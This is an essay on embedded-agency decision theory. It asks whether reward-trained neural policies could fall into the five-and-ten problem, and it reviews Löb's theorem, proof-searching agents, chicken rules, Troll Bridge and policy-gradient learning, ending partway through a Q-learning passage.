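# Do trained neural policies deliberate over their own possible actions?

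## What the argument claims and what would refute it

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about an agent that must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about the money. An agent that can reason about its own behaviour may conclude "if I take the 10, I get nothing", and so take the 5. That conditional is then true because the agent never takes the 10, and in standard logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true.

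*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the puzzle to illustrate a gap in the theory of rational choice. The usual theory tells an agent to pick the action *a* that maximizes some function *f*(*a*), which assumes that the agent can treat outcomes as a function of its actions. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about isn't given such a function. Its own choice is a fact about that world, and if it works out that fact before acting, it is unclear what "would have happened" under the other action. A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if an action were taken. It is *spurious* when an agent uses information about its own choice to reach a false conclusion about an action it doesn't take, and that conclusion helps to cause the choice. The paper presents the case as a sign that something about choice is still poorly understood, not as a forecast that intelligent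 machines will make this mistake.

The agents in this literature are short programs that search for proofs. Most of the systems that engineers train are neural networks, and a network that turns what a system observes into an action is a policy. That difference suggests a sceptical argument:

1. A trained policy is a fixed mapping from observations to actions.
2. A mapping does not compare the predicted outcomes of the system's own possible actions.
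3. Spurious counterfactuals need such a comparison.
4. So spurious counterfactuals cannot arise in a trained policy.

The argument is, in effect, that trained policies do not deliberate, meaning that they do not choose by comparing the predicted outcomes of several of their own possible actions. It has no canonical text. Its four lines come from a blog post about kinds of optimization, readers' comments on that post, and critics of logic-based agents, and none of these writers puts them together.

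### Amortized and direct optimization

The first two premises are based on the distinction between direct and amortized optimization in Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out its answer when it receives the problem. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method game-playing programs use to choose each move by building a tree of possible moves and picking the best branch. An amortized optimizer does the heavy computation beforehand, during training, which produces a function that maps problems directly to solutions. Each later use takes only one evaluation of that function, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

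Readers found errors in the equations of the original post. The formula for the direct case compared a distribution over one variable with a joint distribution over two, and the formula for the amortized case defined a network's parameters while its left-hand side named something else. One commenter proposed a cleaner pair. For direct optimization:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{y\in A} L(y)$$

Here *x* is the situation, *A* is the set of outputs the system can explore, *L*(*y*) measures how bad output *y* is in that situation, and *g*(*x*) is what the system finally puts out. For amortized optimization:

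$$g(x)=f_{\hat\phi}(x),\qquad \hat\phi=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(y,f_\phi(x))\right]$$

Now *f* is the network, φ is its adjustable parameters, *D* is a dataset that pairs situations with good solutions, and *L* measures how far the network's output is from the recorded solution. Both formulas contain a minimization, but direct optimization searches over outputs every time the system acts, while amortized optimization searches over parameters and finishes before the system acts. Reinforcement learning trains on rewards and often has no dataset of correct answers, but Millidge also classes policy-gradient methods as amortized because they use reward only to update the policy.

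Another comment on the post gives an example from language models. A developer with a reward model, a network that scores answers, can generate many answers, score each and keep the best, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can train the language model against the same scores until a single answer tends to score well. Both methods have the same objective, but the second compares answers during training instead of when the model is used.

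*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) has a stricter definition, in which a fully amortized model is a black box that maps a context to a solution and "does not access the objective", while a semi-amortized model uses some information about the objective. Policy learning is typically fully amortized. This supports premise 2 less than it may seem, because a network with no access to the true objective could still have learned an internal stand-in for it.

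The argument also has a gap between its first two premises. The proof-searching agent that takes the 5 is itself a fixed program, and every deterministic search program computes a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. We therefore cannot tell whether a system compares options internally just from the fact that it computes a fixed mapping. The sceptic needs a separate reason to think that nothing resembling a comparison happens inside a trained network.

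Millidge gives a reason for premise 2 but does not assert the premise. Direct optimization typically needs a lot of iteration and search, while current networks have a forward pass (one run from input to output) of fixed length, without recurrence or support for branching computation. Millidge infers that powerful optimizers would be "quite challenging" to implement inside such a network, but is pretty uncertain about this. Millidge allows that training may sometimes produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one, and expects that larger networks or new architectures could change the assessment. The post also describes a way around the limit, which is to spread optimization over several passes, as when a language model's output becomes its next input. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network of fixed depth can look ahead within a single pass.

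The unqualified version of the argument comes from the comments, where two readers disagreed without having looked inside a network. One argued that a policy trained on reward may look as though it pursues a goal while the model is "just evaluating the learned policy". The other objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the space of feed-forward networks (those that pass information once through a fixed series of layers) is so large that it could contain one unnoticed.

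### Why the failure needs a comparison

Premise 3 has the firmest support of the three. Benja Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013) contrasts two proof-searching agents. Vladimir Slepnev's agent tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take this action, my utility is *n*" for every available action, then takes the action with the highest *n*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves its goal. Slepnev's agent is open to the five-and-ten failure because it relies on statements about actions it will not take, which can be true merely because their "if" part is false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids this problem because it relies only on a statement about the action it does take, where the "if" part is true.

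A satisficer, an agent content with any option above some threshold, escapes for the same reason. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is optimal, but that alone does not guarantee that they escape. Fallenstein shows that the problem still arises for a modest kind of agent that has a fallback option and leaves it only if it finds a proof that another action is better. If the fallback is 10 and the alternative is 5, a false statement about the 10 is enough to move the agent to the 5. The problem can therefore affect an agent that only compares two options and is not a full maximizer.

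Some critics think the trouble is narrower still. In an online exchange, *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, one participant traces it to a single shortcut, that of letting the "if" of logic stand in for the "if" of counterfactuals, and expects almost any other design to avoid it. The reply was a case without proofs. An evidential agent judges an action by what it would expect to happen given that it takes the action. Suppose it is certain that it will take the 5. Its probability for taking the 10 is then zero, and the conditional probability it needs in order to evaluate the 10 has no value:

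$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\,\&\,A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

where *A* is taking the 10 and *B* is any result of doing so. The critic conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still held that it is hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability. The sceptical argument about networks picks up from there and places trained policies outside the vulnerable class.

### Selection and control

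*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) helps to locate that class with a related distinction between two kinds of optimization. A selection process constructs candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly proposes a candidate and tests it, is a selection process. A control process gets a single path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly every trajectory and keep the best, so it has to set its course from sensor readings as it flies. A thermostat is a simpler controller. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it picks each move by running a selection process inside.

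In this vocabulary, premise 2 is the claim that trained policies are controllers with no selection inside them. The five-and-ten failure requires a system that acts once and evaluates the alternatives only in a model. A process that actually tries every candidate has a measured result for each, so it needs no counterfactuals, and a thermostat doesn't evaluate the actions it does not take. Demski observes that a search carried out in a model can do no better than the model allows.

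The distinction between selection and control cannot by itself settle whether a network deliberates. Selection describes what happens inside a system, while control describes how well the system performs in its environment, regardless of how it works. Calling a network a controller therefore leaves open what it does between input and output. Demski ends up unsure whether the two terms classify objects or only ways of analysing them, and thinks a game-playing program should be analysed both ways. A commenter on Millidge's post treats direct optimization in a model as a matter of degree.

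### Four conditions

A test of the argument therefore needs conditions that refer to the inside of a system and apply equally to a proof searcher, a game-playing network and a language model. For the five-and-ten failure to be possible, four things must hold of the same choice:

1. The system represents several of its own options.
2. It predicts an outcome for each of them.
3. Those predictions use self-prediction, meaning a representation of what the system itself will do.
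4. The choice depends on a comparison of the predicted outcomes.

Many policy networks output a number for every available action, which seems to meet condition 1. If those numbers are only probabilities of taking each action, they aren't predictions of outcomes, and condition 2 fails. Q-learning instead trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action, and the system then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Millidge classifies Q-learning as amortized optimization, yet it appears to meet every condition except perhaps the third. Calling a method amortized therefore doesn't establish that it does not compare options, and premise 2 needs narrowing before anyone tests it.

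Condition 4 is causal. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations, may find predicted outcomes that the network does not use. Steering tests this condition more directly by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as a result.

The third condition could refer to predicting one's later actions or to predicting the choice one is making now. Ordinary planning involves the first kind of prediction. A chess program that considers a knight move has to assume something about its own reply two moves on. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) argues in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that people, too, may need to predict their future choices in a sequence of decisions to make the present one. Such predictions do not reveal which option the agent is about to take now. The five-and-ten failure requires a prediction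 of *the current choice*, because only "I will take the 5" turns "if I take the 10" into a condition that never holds. Evidence that a network represents its own future moves therefore shows that it meets condition 3 for later actions, but leaves open whether it does so for the current choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent should have predictions of this second kind. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known opponents. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi states their shared view that, without further assumptions, probabilities for one's own options involve no contradiction but play no useful role in deliberation. Alan Hájek (2016) answers with everyday cases in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. In one, someone is torn between two job offers when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. That person would naturally think they are now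 more likely to accept that offer, even though they are still deliberating.

Hájek also shows how a person's other beliefs can give them probabilities for their own actions. In his example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigns to her worrying is then also his probability of going to Iraq. Rabinowicz gives the general form, in which the probabilities of consequences given actions, together with those of actions given consequences, determine the probabilities of the actions. If the same holds for trained networks, a network's prediction of its own actions could follow from other things it has learned, without anyone building it in and whether or not it is useful.

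Rabinowicz also considers a divided mind, in which one module holds predictions and another makes choices without access to some of them. A system built that way would contain a prediction of its present choice but still fail condition 3, because it would not use that prediction to predict outcomes.

Meeting all four conditions makes a system vulnerable but doesn't guarantee that it will choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take the 10 and, when asked about taking the 5, thinks "I'd have to be blind". Her counterfactual is absurd, but she still takes the 10. A bad choice also doesn't prove that there was a spurious counterfactual. An amortized system learns to reproduce the solutions in its training data, so a network trained on the recorded choices of a failing agent could take the 5 by imitation, without having evaluated the 10.

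### A weak and a strong form

The sceptical conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that no formal proofs occur in networks, so the self-fulfilling proof, which rests on Löb's theorem (a result about provability), can't occur in them. The strong form is that nothing playing the same role occurs either. On this reading, no information a network has about its own choice, whatever its source, helps produce that choice by distorting the network's evaluation of the alternative.

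The weak form is easy to believe of a network that answers in a single pass, but it gives little protection, as another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples shows. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad things would follow. So it expects the right path to turn out badly, and it goes left. If that reasoning is why it always goes left, something has gone wrong, even though the agent has proved nothing. Its uncertainty about its own action kept the probabilities well defined but didn't make them sensible. A false prediction can also persist without a proof, because an agent that avoids an action it wrongly expects to turn out badly may never see the result that would correct it.

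A trained network that behaved like this agent, and for the same reason, would refute the strong form but not the weak form. Conversely, a language model that writes out a formal proof in topology refutes the blanket statement that networks do not produce proofs, but not the strong form, because the proof is not about the model's own options.

A single trained policy that met conditions 1, 2 and 4 would refute premise 2, which is a general claim. The conclusion would then lose its support, but it could still be true. Refuting the conclusion would require finding a trained policy that meets all four conditions, where the self-prediction is about the present choice, and showing that a false verdict on the untaken action helped cause what the policy did. Failing to find such a case would not establish the "cannot" in line 4, because that word also covers networks nobody has trained yet.

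## The proof-searching agent that takes five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant give the code of one proof-searching agent, A, and of its world, U. Both programs can refer to each other's source code and to their own through quining, a technique that lets a program contain its own description. Slightly reworded, they are:

```
A():    # the agent
    look for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
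        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():    # the world
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

A() is the agent's action and U() is the number of dollars it gets. The arrow is the "if" of standard logic. The agent takes the 10 by default and switches to the 5 only if it finds a proof that the 5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 10 in fact pays more.

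### Löb's theorem

The explanation rests on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb showed that it can then prove P itself. With □P standing for "P is provable":

$$\Box(\Box P \to P)\to\Box P$$

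A system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the statement sounds like a harmless expression of trust, which the system should be able to prove for any P. But if the system could prove the statement for "0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that the system has already proved □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

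1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is also provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together make P provable, and by the assumption P is then true.
4. So if L is provable, then P. But this is just what L amounts to, so the system has proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by line 4, P follows.

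The argument needs only three properties of provability: it carries over from sentences to their consequences, provable sentences are provably provable, and every theorem counts as provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy have the same properties, and become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L. Löb's theorem therefore applies to idealized believers as well as to arithmetic. It doesn't automatically apply to trained networks, because a network may not believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

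The theorem is relevant to agents because they can prove things about themselves. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the theorem captures the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### The derivation

Let P be this sentence:

$$(A()=5 \to U()=5)\ \text{and}\ (A()=10 \to U()=0)$$

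The first half follows from the code of the world, while the second half looks plainly false. The derivation runs:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof of P, or of some other sentence with x greater than y. Either way, it returns 5.
3. The world returns 5 when the agent does, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is now false, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true, like any conditional with a false "if" part.
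5. Both halves of P hold. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the source code of the two programs, which the formal system can examine too. The system therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

Every line of the proof is valid, and P is a true sentence about this agent. "If A() = 10, then U() = 10" is also true, and the agent can prove it from the world's code alone, but the agent's code doesn't use that proof. The agent fails because it is designed to treat a true logical conditional as a forecast of what would happen. A longer search only makes it more likely to find the spurious proof.

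Line 2 assumes that the agent will find a proof if one exists, but no real computer can always do this. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so finite resources won't necessarily prevent the failure.

The agent can make this mistake without searching for proofs itself. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The other program looks for a proof that a certain action yields 5 and any alternative yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes that action, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent passes up the 10. Checking that an argument is valid therefore doesn't protect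 an agent when the argument is about its own choice.

### Why the 5 wins and not the 10

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online presentation of the same material, a reader called Jozdien asked why the agent couldn't instead prove that the 10 pays 10 and the 5 pays 0, and so take the 10. Demski replied that the agent's code checks for a proof that the 5 is better before it checks for a proof that the 10 is better. If we swapped the checks, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take the 10.

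Eigil Rischel saw a worse problem. If both arguments worked, the system would prove both that the agent takes the 5 and that it takes the 10, so the system would be inconsistent. After another reader, Gurkenglas, replied, Rischel found the step that fails. The agent takes the 5 only if a certain proof exists, but to show that it takes the 10, the system would have to prove that there are no proofs in favour of the 5. In doing so it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can do that.

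Demski also considered an agent with no default action, which searches for a proof that either action beats the other and acts on the first one it finds. The order of the search then determines which action it takes. People who write theorem provers usually think of proofs as a fixed set to search, so they could easily choose an order that favours the $5 without noticing.

### Choosing a better search order

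One repair is to have the agent look at short proofs first. This works in the simple world above, because the agent can quickly prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But MIRI's web version of *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

In Slepnev's example, the world program runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof about the 10 must work through that computation, but the spurious proof in favour of the 5 can skip it, since the computation never runs. An agent that first examines the actions with the shortest proofs may then take the 5. If the computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same agent is right to take the 5, but it still does so because of a spurious proof. A good choice is therefore not evidence that the agent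 evaluated its options properly.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when a search order leads to the failure in one class of agents. For each action, these agents check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one for which a proof exists. They then take the action with the highest recorded payoff. If an agent can prove it won't take an action, it can prove any payoff for that action, so it records the first payoff on the list. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

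Write *f*₅ and *f*₁₀ for the first payoffs on the lists for the 5 and the 10. Leaving ties aside, the agent takes the 5 when

$$5>f_{10}\quad\text{and}\quad f_5>f_{10}$$

An agent that first looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $0 meets both conditions and takes the $5. If it first looked for a proof that each action pays $10, it would take the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only order that guarantees the best choice in every such problem starts with the best possible payoff for every action.

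The derivation also shows that the problem depends on the agent knowing a good deal about how it searches. Knowing its source code in some general sense isn't enough to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof before any other".

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent should immediately do anything it proves it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds this rule into an agent that:

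1. takes an action at once if the formal system proves that the agent won't take it;
2. otherwise finds, for every action, a payoff that provably follows from it;
3. takes the action with the highest payoff.

The agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof.

This works because a sound system, meaning one that proves only truths, can't produce the spurious proof. Suppose it proved that the agent gets 0 if it takes the 10. It also proves, from the code of the world, that the agent gets 10 if it takes the 10. Together these prove that the agent won't take the 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. Step 1 never takes effect, but its presence keeps the system from proving what the agent will do.

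Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its code might delete the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that the rule checks for proofs about the action itself, while the trouble may come from proofs about something correlated with the action. For example, an agent might always picture the number it is about to choose. We might then prove from a brain scan that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose the 5. If it chose the 10, it would picture a 10, so supposing that it chooses the 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows.

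This objection fails against Slepnev's agent. The facts about the picture together imply that the agent won't take the 10, so a proof of that exists too, the oracle reports it, and step 1 applies. The objection is stronger against a program that checks proofs one at a time. Scott Garrabrant raised the same worry in the *Decision Theory* comments, noting that such a program might miss the proof of "I take 5" but find a proof of "I take 5 and 1+1=2", and use that to complete the Löbian argument.

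### Taking the highest provable payoff

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a related repair that needs no explicit chicken rule. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it first checks whether either action yields $10, finds the non-spurious proof that taking the $10 does, and stops searching.

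Spurious proofs can't lead this agent to a worse choice. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome, which would do no harm.

The guarantee covers only the agent's evaluation of its own options. Suppose the same procedure advises a program that always outputs Low, where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein also note that the agent can find the best action only when a proof of its outcome exists, which is a problem in a world with chance events.

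A further cost shows up in Troll Bridge, a decision problem that Abram Demski presents in *Troll Bridge* and whose results are due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying away is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff, and it reasons within PA:

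1. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, and crosses anyway.
2. It must then also have a proof that crossing yields something better, since it takes the action with the highest provable payoff.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10.
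6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays away.

Demski doesn't fault the agent for staying away, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that crossing would blow up the bridge seems wrong, because the agent is treating PA's consistency as if it depended on whether it crosses.

A reply below the post draws a more general lesson from chess. A player should work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid a move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. This circular reasoning can arise without any theorem about provability, and a learned evaluation could in principle contain such reasoning.

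### Probabilities and exploration

For an agent that uses conditional probabilities, the failure begins when it conditions on an action with probability zero, which gives an undefined 0/0. This is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that knows its own source code is then certain which action it will take and gives every other action a probability of zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it could mean to condition on such an action, since an algorithm would have to violate the laws of logic to output something other than its actual output.

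An undefined value isn't a false one, but a working program has to replace it with something, and the agent may then reject the action because of what the programmer chose. Under a probabilistic chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one leading framework the rule may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

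Adding ordinary uncertainty helps less than one might think. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can, as MIRI points out, have the usual problem within that 95%. Gurkenglas suggested a cleverer version in which the agent always leaves an infinitesimal chance ε of taking the other bill. The agent then looks for a proof that its expected payoff is some linear function of its probabilities. Suppose it finds the spurious function on which the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It takes the 5 with probability 1−ε and actually expects

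$$5(1-\varepsilon)+10\varepsilon=5+5\varepsilon$$

whereas the spurious function gives 5−5ε. The proof would make itself false instead of true, so the Löbian argument breaks down.

Garrabrant answered with an example involving twins. Two agents with the same source code each face a five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Let *p* be the probability that an agent takes the 10. The agent can prove that it and its twin act alike, which makes its payoff 5+5*p*. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the 5, which makes its payoff 5−5*p*. Gurkenglas had not specified what the agent should do with conflicting functions, so Garrabrant assumed that it falls back on the 5. Both twins then take the 5, which completes the proof.

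The agent disregards proofs about its own action because there is always some chance it will do otherwise, but this precaution doesn't cover proofs about its twin. Because the twin behaves the same way, those proofs can still give the agent information about its present choice. Gurkenglas replied that each twin has its own source of chance, so neither can prove that they will match exactly. Garrabrant thought that private randomness that affects nothing else in the world in effect gives the agent a correct counterfactual, and so assumes the separation between agent and world that the example was meant to question.

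With exploration, the agent sometimes actually takes the action that looks worse, so over enough similar choices it can learn realistic payoffs. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

Exploration has its own limits. Garrabrant notes that an agent without a reset button will eventually explore something irreversible, such as switching itself off. An action may also have different results when it is a random exception than when it is the agent's settled choice. In MIRI's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A one-off random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer can't predict it, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

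*Troll Bridge* presents these repairs as a series of related rules, under which an agent takes an action if it can prove it won't, if the action's probability is zero, if that probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε. A troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for one of these reasons can make the Löbian argument apply again. A probabilistic agent with the chicken rule refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because it is certain the bridge would explode and doesn't weigh the risk. One learning agent may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

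The post also describes a case that favours the sceptic. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent explores but doesn't reason about proofs. If its initial expectation of crossing is high enough, it crosses and carries on. It may also get stuck on the wrong side if the troll punishes its exploratory crossings, but Demski sees nothing wrong with how it reacts to that experience. Demski concludes that Troll Bridge seems to concern only agents that reason logically.

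### Does the example only show that logic is brittle?

Abe Dillon, another commenter on *Decision Theory*, sees the five-and-ten problem as one more example of how badly logic-based systems cope with the real world, and says this is why engineers have largely replaced them with statistical ones. He argues that an agent in the real world would never know its own actions for certain. He also rejects the idea that the line between agent and environment is blurred, because a processor has a definite number of pins and a person has a definite number of motor neurons.

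A commenter called dxu responded that inputs and outputs are abstractions over physical arrangements. An agent that takes them literally cannot represent the possibility of something damaging its hardware or reading its internal state. This is a good reason for an agent to model itself as part of the world, but it doesn't show that statistical systems suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

Demski did not answer Dillon, but two of his replies to another reader, Ian Televan, are relevant to the objection. Televan had argued that the agent makes no error, because nothing in its code tells it to maximize its payoff. Demski replied that it is still a bad design, and that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write it by accident. Something like it had once been seriously proposed. This is a fair warning to people who build proof-based agents, but it doesn't address Dillon's objection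 that hardly anyone builds them for practical purposes.

In his other reply, Demski concedes more to the sceptic. The problem disappears if the agent can separate itself from its environment and reason only about the environment, ignoring what it knows about its own source code. Benson-Tilsen describes a precise way to do this, in which the agent asks what payoff any program that takes the 10 would receive, rather than what follows if the agent itself takes the 10. The answer is 10, and no fact about the agent's own choice can change it. By the same reasoning, a program that feeds each candidate action into a model of the world avoids the problem as long as the model contains no information about which action the program will choose.

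The boundary is a disadvantage when the environment contains copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as a fixed part of the environment, with some probability *q* of cooperation, expects 2*q* from cooperating and 2*q*+1 from defecting. It therefore defects, as does its twin, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Many decision theorists consider this result rational, but others want agents that can recognize their copies, which requires the self-knowledge that a boundary would exclude.

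### What the failure needs

The proof-searching agent meets all four conditions. It represents both bills, assigns a payoff to each, uses its own source code to derive those payoffs, and acts on the comparison. Its self-prediction concerns the choice it is making now. But the agent is a direct optimizer, because it searches when it acts, and so it doesn't refute the sceptic's premise about trained policies.

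Dillon is right that parts of the mechanism are specific to logic. A trained network that failed in the same way would need substitutes for those parts, such as a learned association between its own unusual actions and bad outcomes.

| What the failure needs | Form in the proof-searching agent | Particular to proof search? |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of predicted outcomes | The test of whether x is greater than y | No |
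| Information about the present choice, used in the predictions | The agent's own source code, or that of a twin | No |
| A way for that information to distort the verdict on the untaken action | A conditional that is true because its "if" part is false | The logical conditional is, but distortion is not |
| A verdict that helps cause the choice supporting it | Löb's theorem | The theorem is, but the circle is not |
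| Something that tips the circle towards the worse action | The order in which the agent checks proofs | The order of proofs is, but a bias is not |
| Enough knowledge of the search, and enough time, to complete the proof | A known search order and a long search | Yes |
| No experience that corrects the verdict | The agent never takes the 10 | No |

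## A reward-trained policy that answers in one pass

The sceptical argument is most convincing for a network that has learned only from rewards and answers in a single forward pass. Suppose such a network faces the five-and-ten choice thousands of times, and its reward each time is the money it takes. It has no theorem prover and no access to its own code, but it can still end up taking the 5 under two common training methods.

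### Learning from one reward at a time

A policy-gradient method adjusts a network so that actions become more likely when they bring in more reward. The smallest network for this choice has one adjustable score for each bill, θ₅ and θ₁₀. It takes the 10 with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\theta_{10}}}{e^{\theta_5}+e^{\theta_{10}}}$$

and its expected payoff is 10*p* + 5(1−*p*), or 5 + 5*p*. A small increase in θ₁₀ raises *p* at the rate *p*(1−*p*), so it raises the expected payoff at the rate 5*p*(1−*p*).

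The agent doesn't know the payoffs and can't calculate this slope, so it has to estimate the slope from experience. *Small steps no more* (2025) sets out the standard rule. After each choice, the agent raises the score of the bill it took, in proportion to the reward, and lowers the score of the other bill. With a learning rate of 1, θ₁₀ changes in one of two ways:

- The agent takes the 10, with probability *p*, and θ₁₀ rises by 10(1−*p*).
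- The agent takes the 5, with probability 1−*p*, and θ₁₀ falls by 5*p*.

The average change is therefore

$$p\cdot 10(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot 5p=5p(1-p)$$

This is 1.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when *p* is 0.01. An agent that takes the 10 only 1% of the time therefore learns to prefer it about 25 times more slowly than an agent that takes it half the time.

Neither update uses a prediction of the reward from the other bill. Because both rewards are positive, taking the 5 makes the agent more likely to take the 5 again. If *p* starts at 0.5, a single trial of the 5 at this high learning rate cuts *p* to about 0.7%. The advantage of the 10 shows up only in the average over many trials. Many implementations subtract a running average of past rewards from each new reward before updating, so that a below-average reward makes an action less likely. This compares the new reward only with rewards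 the agent received earlier.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that every deterministic policy has a gradient of zero, so a policy certain to take the 5 would never change. But it also proves that this learning rule cannot reduce an action's probability faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of trials. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops trying either bill. *Small steps no more* proves that with any constant learning rate, the agent's probability of taking the best action approaches 1, except in cases with a total probability of zero. Natural and normalized policy gradient, two more aggressive variants, may repeat a worse action forever.

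These guarantees do not cover deep networks. The proofs concern agents with a separate score for each action, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them only to scores that are linear functions of known features. Convergence can also be extremely slow. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation of the method on a problem where two actions are almost equally good and many others are clearly worse. If the learning rate is too high, the agent "picks a winner" between the top two at random before it has learned which is better, and from then on it behaves like an agent with a very bad starting probability.

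If a policy-gradient agent still takes the 5 when training stops, it has therefore had bad luck or too little training. Its scores set the probabilities of its actions and do not predict payoffs, so it has no false belief about the 10.

### A false value and its correction

Q-learning gives an agent something closer to a belief, because the agent chooses by its estimates of the reward from each action. After taking action *a*, it moves the estimate *Q*(*a*) part of the way towards the reward *r* that it received:

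$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,(r-Q(a))$$

Here α is the step size. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table and produces all the estimates in one pass.

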